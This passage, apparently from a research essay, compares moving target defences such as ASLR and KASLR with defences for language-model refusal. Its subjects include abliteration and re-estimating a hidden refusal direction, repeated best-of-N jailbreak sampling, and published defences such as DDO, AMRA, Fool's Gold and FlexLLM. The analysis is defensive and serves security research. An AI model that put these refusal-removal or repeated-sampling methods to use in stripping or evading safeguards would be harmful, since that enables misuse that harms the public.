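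*Machine Learning Based Resilience Testing of an Address Randomization Cyber Defense* (2023), the journal paper on the experiment, also found that how well the algorithm predicted varied with the defence's settings. Two simpler learning methods could detect whether a network was using the defence. The score of 0.2 is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of algorithm, and a stronger one might predict better. The researchers suggest changing the pattern before an attacker has time to learn it, or adding fake data to the traffic.

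### Parts left in place

Moving target defences have failed on several widely used systems because they left some components in place. Evans and colleagues point out that Apple's Mac OS X Snow Leopard moved its libraries but not the stack, the heap or the program's own code. On Windows, developers had to turn on randomisation when they built a library. Hobson and colleagues report that some widely used libraries lacked the setting, and attackers concentrated on those.

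A recent example is KASLR, which Android phones use to place the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the whole device, at a random address. *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025), from Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, explains how to locate the kernel's data without a leak that reveals the random address. The kernel keeps a map of the phone's entire physical memory, and on these phones the map always starts at the same address. Google's Pixel phones also load the kernel into the same part of physical memory each time they start, so the kernel's data has a second, predictable address in the map.

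The map stays in one place because Linux supports adding memory while a device is running. The developers put the map as low as possible to leave room for memory that a phone will probably never have. They could have supported this and also randomised the map's location, but decided it wasn't worth the engineering effort. When Project Zero reported the two problems, the Linux and Pixel teams replied that both were intended behaviour.

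Loading the kernel at a random physical location helps only partly. Project Zero restarted a Samsung phone 100 times, each time running the same program, which filled about 5 gigabytes of memory. The program received some of the same physical pages every time. Because the kernel's map of physical memory is fixed, an attacker could predict the kernel's addresses for those pages.

Some attacks don't depend on the part that moves. An attacker who gets a website to run malicious database commands, for instance, doesn't need to know where anything is in memory. Other attacks need only the distance between two pieces of data. ASLR moves a record as a whole, so data that overflows from one field into the next does the same damage wherever the record is.

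Attackers can also change methods in response to a defence. Instruction set randomisation, the secret encoding of a program's instructions, does nothing against attacks that reuse the program's own code. One attack on Adobe's PDF reader reused code to get past ASLR on Windows Vista and Windows 7. Hobson and colleagues describe a version of instruction set randomisation that gave attackers an opening because it ran some short instruction sequences without decoding them, to stay compatible with certain programs.

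### One leak that reveals the rest

PaX moves each of three memory regions as a block, so one leaked address reveals all the others in its region. Programs can leak addresses in fairly ordinary ways, such as in an error message or a reply that accidentally includes leftover memory contents.

*The Illusion of Randomness* measures this weakness with correlation entropy, which is the entropy of the distance between two objects:

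correlation entropy = H(address of B − address of A)

If the distance between objects A and B is fixed, the correlation entropy is zero, and a leak of A's address reveals B's exactly. If the distance has 20 bits of entropy, an attacker who knows A's address needs about an hour to try every possibility at 300 guesses a second. In the paper's terms, two objects are independent when the distance between them is at least as hard to guess as either address alone. Many objects on current systems are not independent because the operating system places them one after another from a shared starting point, which is faster and simpler.

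The obvious repair is to give each library its own random position, as in Address Space Layout Permutation, a proposal that Hobson and colleagues mention. Shacham and colleagues considered also reordering the functions inside a library. They concluded that this would hinder attacks that need several functions, but that guessing the location of a single function would be as easy as before. Reordering would also make it harder for programs to save memory by sharing one copy of a library.

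Reordering doesn't stop leaks either. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies JIT-ROP, an attack that can reuse a program's code even after ASLR has rearranged it in small pieces. The attacker learns the arrangement while the program runs, so having many possible arrangements offers little protection.

### Secrets inside the running program

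A program has to use its own secrets. If its instructions are encoded with a secret key, part of the program has to decode them, and Evans and colleagues note that both the key and the code that applies it are often in memory. This makes deputy attacks possible, in which the attacker gets the program to apply the secret.

A program's data can serve the same purpose. In one attack on PaX, the attacker overwrote only the last part of an already randomised address. The rest was still correct, so the altered address pointed to something useful nearby, even though the attacker never found out where in memory that was.

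This is arguably what Hobson and colleagues call a failure of coverage, since the machinery that applies the secret is a fixed part of the system and gives the attacker what the moving part was supposed to hide. N-variant systems, which run several versions of a program side by side, have no secret to steal, but Evans and colleagues warn that each version contains its own decoding machinery, which an attacker may be able to misuse in all of them at once.

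### Movement at the wrong time

In an experiment on Sandia's aircraft network, an attacker secretly recorded the messages to and from one device. The attacker captured all of them when addresses were fixed, but only about 3% when addresses were shuffled and the attacker kept listening to one address. That is the share expected by chance with 31 addresses.

Jenkins and colleagues then assumed that the attacker could find the new address after some delay. The network sends messages in batches called frames, and the defence changed addresses every 25 frames. An attacker who needed 8 frames to find the new address captured 70% of the messages, and one who needed 16 captured 40%. An attacker who needed 32 frames got nothing, because the address had changed again by then. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figures:

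share captured = 1 − (frames needed to find the address ÷ frames between changes)

The formula applies only when the attacker is faster than the defence. It gives 68% for the first attacker and 36% for the second. The defence would have to change addresses at least every 8 frames to keep the first attacker's share at zero.

Instruction set randomisation had a timing problem too. An early design set the key when the developer built the program and never changed it, which gave an attacker time to find the key one byte at a time. A later system, RISE, chose a new key after every crash, so a wrong guess that crashed the program no longer helped with the next guess. Hobson and colleagues consider RISE timely against that attack, but not against guesses that leave the program running.

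Windows and macOS still move some regions of memory only when the computer restarts. *The Illusion of Randomness* calls this a flaw, because someone who can run a program on the machine can find a library's location and use it to attack other programs. A similar delay would affect a scheme that Hobson and colleagues discuss, in which an app store gives each user a slightly different version of a program. An attacker who targets one user would have until that user's next update to study and exploit that version.

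### What good design repaired

The 216-second attack depended on 32-bit computers, and Shacham and colleagues thought moving to 64-bit machines was the most promising solution. They expected at least 40 bits to be available for randomisation, too many for anyone to guess over a network unnoticed. But *The Illusion of Randomness* measured only 19 bits for large Linux libraries, which shows that system designers don't always use the space they have.

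IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, can give network defenders even more room. Green, MacFarland and colleagues, in *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*, calculate that scanning the addresses available to a defender at a billion per second would take over 500 years. But they considered space only one of seven necessary properties. They found at least two concerns with each of the four network defences they examined, and three of the proposals left at least one property unspecified or unevaluated. Carroll, Crouse and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of network address shuffling as a moving target defense*, used probability models to conclude that shuffling addresses is acceptable when a large network contains few vulnerable machines, but that it burdens legitimate users.

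Even imperfect moving target defences have changed what attackers have to do. Hobson and colleagues say that, because of ASLR, attackers now have to find a leak or guess again for each new machine. Many attacks that would once have taken over a program now only crash it, which Evans and colleagues count as a success because a crash exposes no confidential data. But Shacham and colleagues thought the only benefit of 32-bit ASLR was to slow the spread of computer worms a little.

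Project Zero says that KASLR should not be trusted to stop an attacker who can already run code on the device, but still considers it important against attackers who can reach the device only over a network. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights is more like the first kind. Project Zero also reports that the fixed map and the Pixel's fixed loading address made its own attack much simpler and probably more reliable, which suggests that complete randomisation would have made even a local attack harder.

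## What can still move after the weights are downloaded

A developer can randomise the refusal signal before release, distribute copies that differ, or move the signal in the next version, but once an attacker has downloaded a copy, only the attacker can change it. ASLR and similar defences protect running systems that the defender still controls, so coverage, unpredictability and timeliness apply very differently to a downloaded model file.

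### The three conditions for a file that never changes

Timeliness is the first requirement to fail. The defender has to move after the attacker's last observation, but the defender's last change to a downloaded model came before the attacker's first observation. Hobson and colleagues say that a single movement is of limited use unless the attacker is also restricted to a single attack. An attacker who works offline has no such restriction and can start again from the original file if an attempt ruins the model.

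*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) points out that the developer doesn't see failed attempts either, because released weights send no reports back. So public tools can make many attempts automatically. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) gave Heretic, one of these tools, 200 attempts and counted the most successful. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one in 200 would work about 98% of the time.

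Coverage requires that the fixed part of the system reveal nothing about the moving part, and that the fixed part alone not be enough for an attack. After a download there is no moving part, so the first requirement holds trivially. Coverage then depends only on whether an attacker can remove refusal from a file that doesn't change.

A random choice made before release is hard to count as the moving part, because the rest of the model has to work with that choice. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes AMRA, a defence that replaces the activations carrying refusal with random stand-ins called aliases. An alias alone does not trigger refusal in later layers, so AMRA also corrects the later parts of the model that read from the residual stream. Those corrections depend on the aliases and are stored in the same file. Any model that still refuses must contain whatever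 it needs to detect its own refusal signal.

Unpredictability seems more promising because activations have so many dimensions. Suppose a developer builds a refusal direction for the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 by randomly choosing the sign of each of the direction's 5,120 numbers. There would be 2^5,120 possible directions, far too many for anyone to guess. That is 5,120 bits of entropy, compared with 28 bits for the best-hidden part of a Linux program in the measurements by Hobson and colleagues.

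But the attacker doesn't have to guess. The refusal direction is a difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and an attacker can measure that difference on the defended model itself. Let x be an activation, let E stand for an average, and let Q be a secret rotation that the developer applies to every activation and compensates for elsewhere in the model. In the original model the difference is d. In the defended model it is

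E[Qx | harmful] − E[Qx | harmless] = Q(E[x | harmful] − E[x | harmless]) = Qd

An attacker can re-estimate the signal by measuring it afresh on the defended model. This gives Qd, where the signal now lies, without the attacker having to learn Q or d. Hobson and colleagues write that once the movement is no longer secret, the attacker "need not guess at all". Guessing an N-bit key takes up to 2^N tries, but re-estimation takes the same few hundred prompts whether the rotation has 5,120 bits of entropy or none.

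Entropy of location is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to attack an open model. *SoK*, a survey of software diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, similarly points out that entropy somewhat overestimates the security of programs, because two variants can differ internally and still be vulnerable to the same attack. A defence can make an attack harder by making the attacker's measurement inaccurate, but the number of places where the signal could have gone has little to do with how inaccurate the measurement becomes.

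Moving the refusal signal once, before release, can still break what an attacker prepared in advance, such as a refusal direction measured on another model or a saved set of weight changes. Tools built for ordinary models may also stop working. Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO, a defence that plants a false signal for the attacker to measure. It cut the attack success rate of Heretic, a ready-made tool, from 88.7% to 18% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though an attacker who measured repeatedly still reached 65%. DDO uses a decoy rather than a random location, but the result shows how much less effective a ready-made tool can be when a model doesn't match its assumptions. Heretic requires no expertise in machine learning, so many of its users probably couldn't repair it themselves, but one skilled person could publish a new version for everyone to use.

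### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The principle is useful because designs tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. ASLR follows it, since its design is public and only the current addresses are secret.

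Researchers who publish defences for open models mostly accept the principle. Muhamed and colleagues name it and assume an attacker who knows that the developer used DDO, can inspect the weights and activations, and can adapt the attack accordingly. Russinovich also considers attackers who know the defence, and derives a new attack from each defended model before judging the results. Truong measures refusal again after applying each defence but tests only the standard way of removing refusal, which is a weaker test.

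The key is harder to identify. A cipher's key stays with its users, and an ASLR address stays inside a machine that the attacker hasn't yet taken over. An open model has to run on the attacker's computer without the developer's help, so every secret it needs to refuse must come with it. The developer can delete the random numbers used to place the signal, but their effect is still in the weights.

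Muhamed and colleagues do assume that their attacker has no access to the model as it was before the defence and cannot fine-tune. Ruling out fine-tuning limits the attacker's effort rather than knowledge, and fine-tuning takes little effort. According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper-resistant methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams tested them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Muhamed and colleagues reply that most people who strip refusal use public tools that involve no training. That fairly describes casual users, but it gives little reassurance about anyone with some skill and a reason to persist.

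The undefended original is closer to a real key, because the developer can keep it private and the defence depends on that. Unlike with a key, the developer cannot replace it if it leaks, since a new original would not match the defended copies that people already have.

Russinovich's defence, Fool's Gold, also relies on a secret outside the model. It lets the attacker remove refusal but trains the model to give plausible, wrong answers afterwards. This works only against attackers who don't already have the right answers, and Russinovich's main claim doesn't cover attackers with an independent source of them.

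### When a clean twin is already public

A clean twin is a public copy of the same model without the defence. If one exists, an attacker can ignore the defended version and remove refusal from the twin. Truong therefore intends AMRA mainly for developers who have not yet released their model. Russinovich explicitly assumes that no clean twin is public and says that one would void Fool's Gold. An attacker could also compare the twin with the defended model to see what the defence changed.

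The condition rules out every open model that is already public in undefended form, including the models used in the experiments. Truong tested AMRA on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and Russinovich tested Fool's Gold on eight models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Russinovich treats public models as stand-ins for unreleased ones, which is a reasonable way to study a method, but releasing a defended Llama 3 now would protect nothing because anyone can download the original.

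Muhamed and colleagues present DDO as something a developer, a hosting platform or a later distributor could apply before release, and any of them could run it, since it takes about two minutes on one GPU. But they assume the attacker has no access to the original model. Platforms and distributors often receive a model after its developer has published it, when the original is already available. Only the developer can reliably meet this condition, by applying DDO before anyone outside has the weights.

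The developer also has to keep undefended versions of the model private. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases, in which a small group gets access before the public so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses. If these early testers receive the weights, they need the defended version, because a single leak of the undefended one would give attackers a clean twin. Publishing intermediate versions for open research, as OLMo-3's developer does, carries a similar risk, because an undefended version from late in training might serve an attacker almost as well as an exact twin.

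### A thousand different copies

A developer could give each user a different version of the weights, so that attackers aren't all studying the same file. The idea comes from software diversity, in which a compiler produces variants of a program that behave alike but differ internally. An exploit tuned for one variant should fail on the others.

The vendor has to build a variant for each user, although Larsen and colleagues cite work that cut the time by up to 92% by reusing repeated steps. The distributor has to keep a stock of variants instead of copying a single master. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) adds that the necessary expertise is concentrated in small communities, and suggests that AI agents could generate the variants. The extra work and expertise required may therefore not be what stops anyone from doing the same with models.

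The larger difficulty is that software diversity protects other people's computers. Suppose 1,000 people each run a different variant of a program, and an attacker has an exploit for one variant. The other 999 people are safe from it, and to reach everyone the attacker has to develop 1,000 exploits.

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 people a language model, with the refusal signal in a different place in each copy. One recipient removes refusal and puts the altered model online. The other 999 copies still refuse, but anyone who wants a model that doesn't can download the altered one, so one attack is enough no matter how many variants the developer makes.

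More variants could even help the attackers. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poorly protected, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 was poorly protected would be

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Only the person who happened to receive that copy would need to succeed.

Copy protection for films and music had the same problem. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if defeating one player shows people how to defeat all of them. DVD protection was weak in this way, and the code that defeated it spread across websites and even onto T-shirts. In a stronger system, breaking one player would not help with another. But a film leaked from one player can still reach everyone who wants it, and so can a single altered model.

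That argument depends on how easily people can share files. Biddle and colleagues say that even weak protection works well if people can share only within small, isolated groups. But people share altered language models publicly, and Russinovich reports that they appear within days of the release of essentially every popular model.

Putting a different signal in each copy of a model may slow the sharing of altered versions of the largest models. If all copies were identical, an attacker could share a much smaller file containing only the changes. With different signals, that file might fit only the copy it came from, in which case the attacker would have to share the whole model. Kimi K3, an open model that Russinovich mentions, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The benefit is modest, and it nearly disappears for a model with 8 billion weights,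 which is a routine download.

Instead of distributing separate files, a developer could ship one file that randomises itself each time it loads, as ASLR does with programs. Larsen and colleagues warn that users can disable any randomisation on their own machines. They also say that software diversity requires the variants to stay private, which is impossible when the attacker is the user.

### What researchers have tried with varied copies

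No published proposal appears to vary refusal, or any other language-model safety mechanism, between downloaded copies. The closest work concerns image classifiers. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider a seller who supplies a classifier to many customers, such as owners of self-driving cars. A malicious buyer alters a road sign slightly so that their own car misreads it, then puts the sign where other cars will pass.

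Their method changes each copy without retraining it. The main version adds steep bumps and holes to the classifier's scores, in different places for each buyer. An attacker's search tends to run into one of these, so the altered image it finds is unlikely to work on another copy. In one test on road signs, only 0.5% of attacks worked on another copy, compared with 6.5% when the researchers trained each copy separately with different random numbers.

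Those results depend on two assumptions that fail for open-weight refusal. The first is that the buyer can query the classifier but cannot read its parameters, which stay on a server or inside protected hardware. The second is that the buyer wants to fool someone else's copy. A person removing refusal from a downloaded model can read all its parameters and is attacking their own copy.

Varying the copies also protects less when attackers can get several of them. Zhang and colleagues found that protection declined gradually as buyers pooled their copies. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) reports that, as more buyers joined, the attack images they found depended more on the original model shared by all copies and less on the added features. An improved version of the defense held the success rate of pooled attacks to about 15%, even with many copies.

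*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports weaker results for random variation alone. Attacks built on a model trained with one random seed still worked on a model trained with another. When the attacker trained several models and combined them, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. These results probably differ from the 6.5% figure because the road-sign attacker had only one copy and couldn't see inside it. The stronger attacker is more realistic for open models.

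Giving each person a different copy might at least show who released an altered model. Larsen and colleagues note that a vendor can link each variant to a purchase and trace unauthorised copies to the buyer. Biddle and colleagues expect some people to be uneasy about sharing a file that might identify them, but warn that combining several copies, for example by averaging them, can badly damage the identifying mark. Open models usually have no purchase records, so tracing would require people to register before downloading. According to Casper and colleagues, it is also still difficult to build marks into a model's weights that are both hard to remove and hard to notice.

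### New releases and old copies

A developer can also move the refusal signal from one release to the next. Larsen and colleagues give two reasons for software vendors to vary a program over time. First, attackers often compare a program before and after a security update to find the flaw it fixed, and random changes elsewhere can hide the fix. Second, frequent updates can wear attackers down. If the program needs a server, the server can reject old versions, so attackers have to analyse each new release.

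An open model runs without the developer's server and nobody has to update it, so an attacker who has removed refusal from one version can keep using that version indefinitely. Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing the old version can still make it much less accessible.

On the aircraft network that Jenkins and colleagues studied, an attacker lost the target each time its address changed. Suppose that a developer moves the refusal signal every 180 days and attackers publish an altered version 5 days after each move. If attackers lost access at each move, as they did on that network, they would have a working model for 175 of every 180 days, or 97% of the time. This figure understates their access, because they keep the old model when the new one comes out.

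Rotation therefore protects only the capabilities that the new version has and older models lack. A few days' delay could matter if the new version is much more capable. If it is only slightly better, most attackers can make do with the model they already have, or with an undefended one from another developer.

The delay also costs the attacker little. Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing the signal from an undefended 70-billion-weight model would cost $5 or less. At that price, measuring and removing it again in each of ten successive releases would cost at most about $50. Rotation would do more harm to someone who depends on a tool built to find the signal in its old place, at least until the tool is updated.

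New releases may be more useful for improving the defence than for moving the signal. Biddle and colleagues note that copy-protection vendors expect attackers to break their systems, so they design them to be updated. A model developer can likewise study how attackers defeated one version and change the design of the next. Some evidence suggests that a defence can carry over to a new model. Russinovich finalised the Fool's Gold training method before Qwen3.8-27B was released, then applied it to that model. After refusal removal, 51% of the defended model's answers to hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, compared with about 10% for the undefended model. But the public already had the original Qwen3.8-27B, so the experiment shows only what its developer could have gained by applying the defence before release.

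## Randomising or rotating a model that its provider hosts

A provider that runs a language model on its own servers can change it between requests, which no developer can do to a file that people have already downloaded. An attacker may still have a similar model to study offline, because the hosted model may be adapted from an open one or an old copy of its weights may have leaked. But the attacker can't see which model or settings will handle the next request. Randomising that choice is probably the closest thing to ASLR that language models have, and researchers first tried it in 2023.

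### A random choice among eight chatbots

Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, described what they called the first moving target defence for language models. Their system sends each request to eight chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, a model from Anthropic and four Llama 2 models, two of which were the same 7-billion-weight model at different hosts. It then scores every reply:

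score = quality − α × toxicity

The quality term combines a classifier that recognises refusals with a measure of how closely the reply matches the question. The toxicity term comes from Perspective, an automated tool for rating abusive language, and α sets how much it counts. The system discards replies that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random. Chen and colleagues wanted answers that were both harmless and useful, so they counted refusals as failures and filtered them out too.

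The reported attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0% and the refusal rate from 50% to 0%, but both results come from only four adversarial prompts. The 37.5% figure means that three of the eight chatbots gave a harmful answer to the most successful prompt. Across all four prompts, 5 of the 32 replies were harmful, or about 16%.

The filter, not the random choice, explains the fall to zero. Without the filter, picking at random from the eight replies to the worst prompt would still produce a harmful answer 37.5% of the time. Once the filter had removed the harmful replies, it made no difference to safety which of the others the system picked. *Guardians and Offenders*, a 2025 survey, nevertheless credits the result to random selection.

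Without the filter, rotation could have made things worse. Suppose that each chatbot always responds to the worst prompt in the same way and the system picks one at random each time. An attacker who sends the prompt five times will reach at least one of the three vulnerable chatbots with probability

1 − (5/8)^5 ≈ 90%

A provider that stayed with one of the other five would have given no harmful answers. Anderson and Mitchell found the same problem with rotating among platforms of unequal quality. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to fool the filter.

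### FlexLLM and its changing settings

Running eight models for every request takes a lot of computing power. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, kept a single model and varied its decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. A higher temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They designed the defence to protect companies that rent a model and can't change its weights from attackers who prepare their prompts on a different, open model.

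During set-up, FlexLLM builds 3,990 combinations of settings, or about 12 bits of entropy, from 19 temperatures, 7 values of top-p, 6 of top-k and 5 limits on reply length. It tries each combination on harmful prompts and counts the replies that contain "I'm sorry" to decide how often to use that combination later. ChatGPT also rewords the system prompt, and FlexLLM keeps the versions that resist attack. When a user sends a request, FlexLLM draws a combination of settings at random and adds one of these prompts.

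The weighting rule is puzzling. As published, it is

weight = 1 ÷ (number of refusals + 1)

which favours the settings under which the model refuses harmful prompts least often. The paper elsewhere describes a search for safe settings, so this may be a misprint.

Chen and colleagues tested five models with about 7 billion weights each against four attacks. They also ran two simpler versions, one that kept a single setting and one that picked settings at random without the weighting. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four attacks.

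| Model | No defence | One fixed setting | Plain random settings | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-Llama2 | 32.5% | 50.5% | 49% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 8.5% | 11.5% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Guanaco | 0% | 5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Falcon | 0% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 0% |

The defence had much room to help only on Dolphin, which its developer had deliberately left uncensored. Plain random settings did about as well as a fixed one on every model except Falcon, so randomness alone seems to have contributed little. Most of the benefit probably came from selecting good settings and prompts, which a provider could choose once and then keep fixed. Chen and colleagues did not check this by testing the best setting and prompt held fixed.

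The paper's reported drop in attack success from 74% to 0% overstates the defence's effect, because the 74% is for Dolphin under a rival defence. With no defence, the same attack succeeded on Dolphin only 10% of the time. Two of the tables also list the same four FlexLLM results under different attacks, so the averages are more reliable than the individual rates.

The adaptive test was also uninformative, because the two attacks it used on Llama 2 had already failed completely without any defence. In the test, the attacker told the model to avoid the phrase "I'm sorry", which the set-up phase relies on, and both attacks again succeeded 0% of the time.

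### How much refusals vary by chance

Ordinary language models already behave a little like FlexLLM, because most services pick tokens partly at random. Erik Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how this affects refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion weights, at each of four temperatures and with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. Each model therefore answered each request 20 times, and a larger model sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers.

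Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of requests received more than one kind of reply. Some of these requests received only refusals and partial answers, so the average share fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. The variation was also concentrated in grey areas. By his measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

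Higher temperatures made refusals less consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed altered the outcome for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. But the model also looked safest at temperature 1 when each request was counted once. It gave full answers to about 3% of requests, the lowest rate at any temperature tested, possibly because its replies were less coherent.

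Larsen then estimated how many times someone would have to ask to get a full answer. The median was two tries among the pairs of request and model that produced at least one full answer in 20 tries. Those were 454 of 3,504 pairs (13%), so the median applies mainly to borderline requests. It also excludes any request that a model would answer so rarely that it gave no full answer in 20 tries.

### A persistent attacker needs one success

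If every try is a fresh draw with the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 2% chance per try and 50 independent tries, this gives

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Suppose instead that a system always gives the same reply to the same request, and that it answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses the other 98%. It is exactly as safe as the random system on the first try, but repeating a refused request doesn't help the attacker. The table compares these two systems with a third that makes three independent draws per try and goes with the majority.

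| Tries | Same reply every time | Fresh draw every time | Majority of three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% | 21% |

Taking a majority vote over three draws helps because at least two must produce a harmful answer, though it triples the computing. It lowers the risk only for requests that usually fail to get a harmful answer. If each draw had a 60% chance of producing one, the vote would raise that to about 65%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the results. According to the thesis, changing every character would stop an attack completely but would also make the request nonsensical.

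Real requests don't all have the same chance of success. Suppose that half have a 4% chance per try and half have none. The average is still 2%, but after 50 tries the attacker has succeeded on about 44% of requests instead of 64%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread of chances and find that, for large N,

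share of requests that still hold out ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the model, the attack and the way of judging replies. If α is 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce the share that holds out to about 40% of what it was. That is much slower than the simple formula implies, but it doesn't level off either. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

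They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one try could similarly misjudge a randomised defence.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Their stricter judge had counted no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it counted at least one success for half of the requests.

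That result needs some caution, because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and the judge's mistakes add up over many replies. If the judge scored all 100, wrongly flagging 0.7% of harmless replies would alone produce a 50% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this kind of error. Repetition surely increases the risk, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much.

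Randomness does hinder an attacker who needs the same attack to work every time, such as someone who sells a ready-made prompt. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures this by counting an attack as successful only if all k tries succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time would score 0.9^10, or about 35%, over ten tries. For someone who wants a single harmful answer, the relevant measure is whether at least one try succeeds.

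### Lessons from randomised image classifiers

Researchers had this argument about image classifiers several years earlier. Attackers usually find the slight alteration that makes a classifier misread a picture, such as one of a road sign, by measuring how the classifier responds to small adjustments. Several defences added randomness to make these measurements vary.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that randomisation could do little to protect a classifier. Their attacker knew the classifier's weights and the range of random choices, but not which choice the defence would make next. Someone who holds the public base of a hosted model is in roughly the same position. By averaging over many random draws, the attacker could find a change to the input that worked for nearly all of them, without predicting any one draw.

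One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations, or 13.6 bits. Its designers' own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they had called an attack over many more of these combinations "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. They also reduced accuracy to 0% against a second defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, though without the ten-out-of-ten requirement.

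Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, asked whether the randomness in such defences was useful. They made fixed versions of three defences by using the same seed for every prediction. One defence adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Its fixed version was about as robust as the original once the vote included five copies. The original was less robust than the fixed version against an attacker who resubmitted the same picture, even when each vote used 100 copies. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

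The second defence performed almost the same in its random and fixed versions. The third, DiffPure, was a partial exception. It adds noise to a picture, then cleans it up with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% when the noise was random and 67% when the noise was always the same. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns did as well as full randomness. Three patterns amount to only 1.6 bits of entropy, so any benefit from varying the noise required very little unpredictability.

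Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it, partly because random defences are hard to evaluate. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues likewise found that noise often makes a classifier look robust only because it disrupts the attack used in the test. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), averaging over the randomness has since become the standard test for such defences.

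Testing these defences still takes a lot of computation, and the results can be unstable. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a defence similar to DiffPure did no better than random noise. A later attack on a weaker version of the defence succeeded, but took two days on two powerful GPUs. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that checking an attack against a single random draw can give very unstable results, and also gives results based on 50 draws. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack slower to compute does not make a defence more robust. Needing two GPUs for two days would slow a researcher with many defences to test, but would do little to stop a determined attacker.

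These results may not carry over fully to language models. An attacker can adjust a picture by tiny amounts but has to change a prompt in whole tokens, which makes the search harder. But the argument about repetition still applies, since it depends only on the attacker getting another draw.

### Limits, logs and changes in response to attacks

A host has an advantage against repeated tries because it can limit and record them. If a provider closes an account after five failed tries, the attacker in the earlier example has a 10% chance of success per account. With ten accounts, the attacker gets 50 tries and is back to a 64% chance, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider can link accounts. Logs can help, since many copies of one refused request from different accounts look suspicious.

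A provider could also fix the seed so that the same request always gets the same reply. An attacker could then rarely get a different reply by resending a request, but could still reword it. Even a fixed system may not be perfectly repeatable. In Larsen's tests, between 5 and 12% of requests got different outcomes at temperature 0, where the models should have made no random choices. He suspects that small rounding differences in GPU arithmetic are the cause.

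With limits and logs in place, rotation can add some protection. An attack prepared on the public base or an old copy may work only under some of the provider's settings, and an attacker with few tries may not encounter any of those settings. Random replies also make it harder to learn by trial and error, because the attacker can't easily tell whether a change in wording helped or they got a lucky draw. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which randomness helped against attackers who could see only the outputs. Rotation adds much less against an attacker who can average over the settings offline, unless the hosted model has changed enough that results from the old copy no longer apply.

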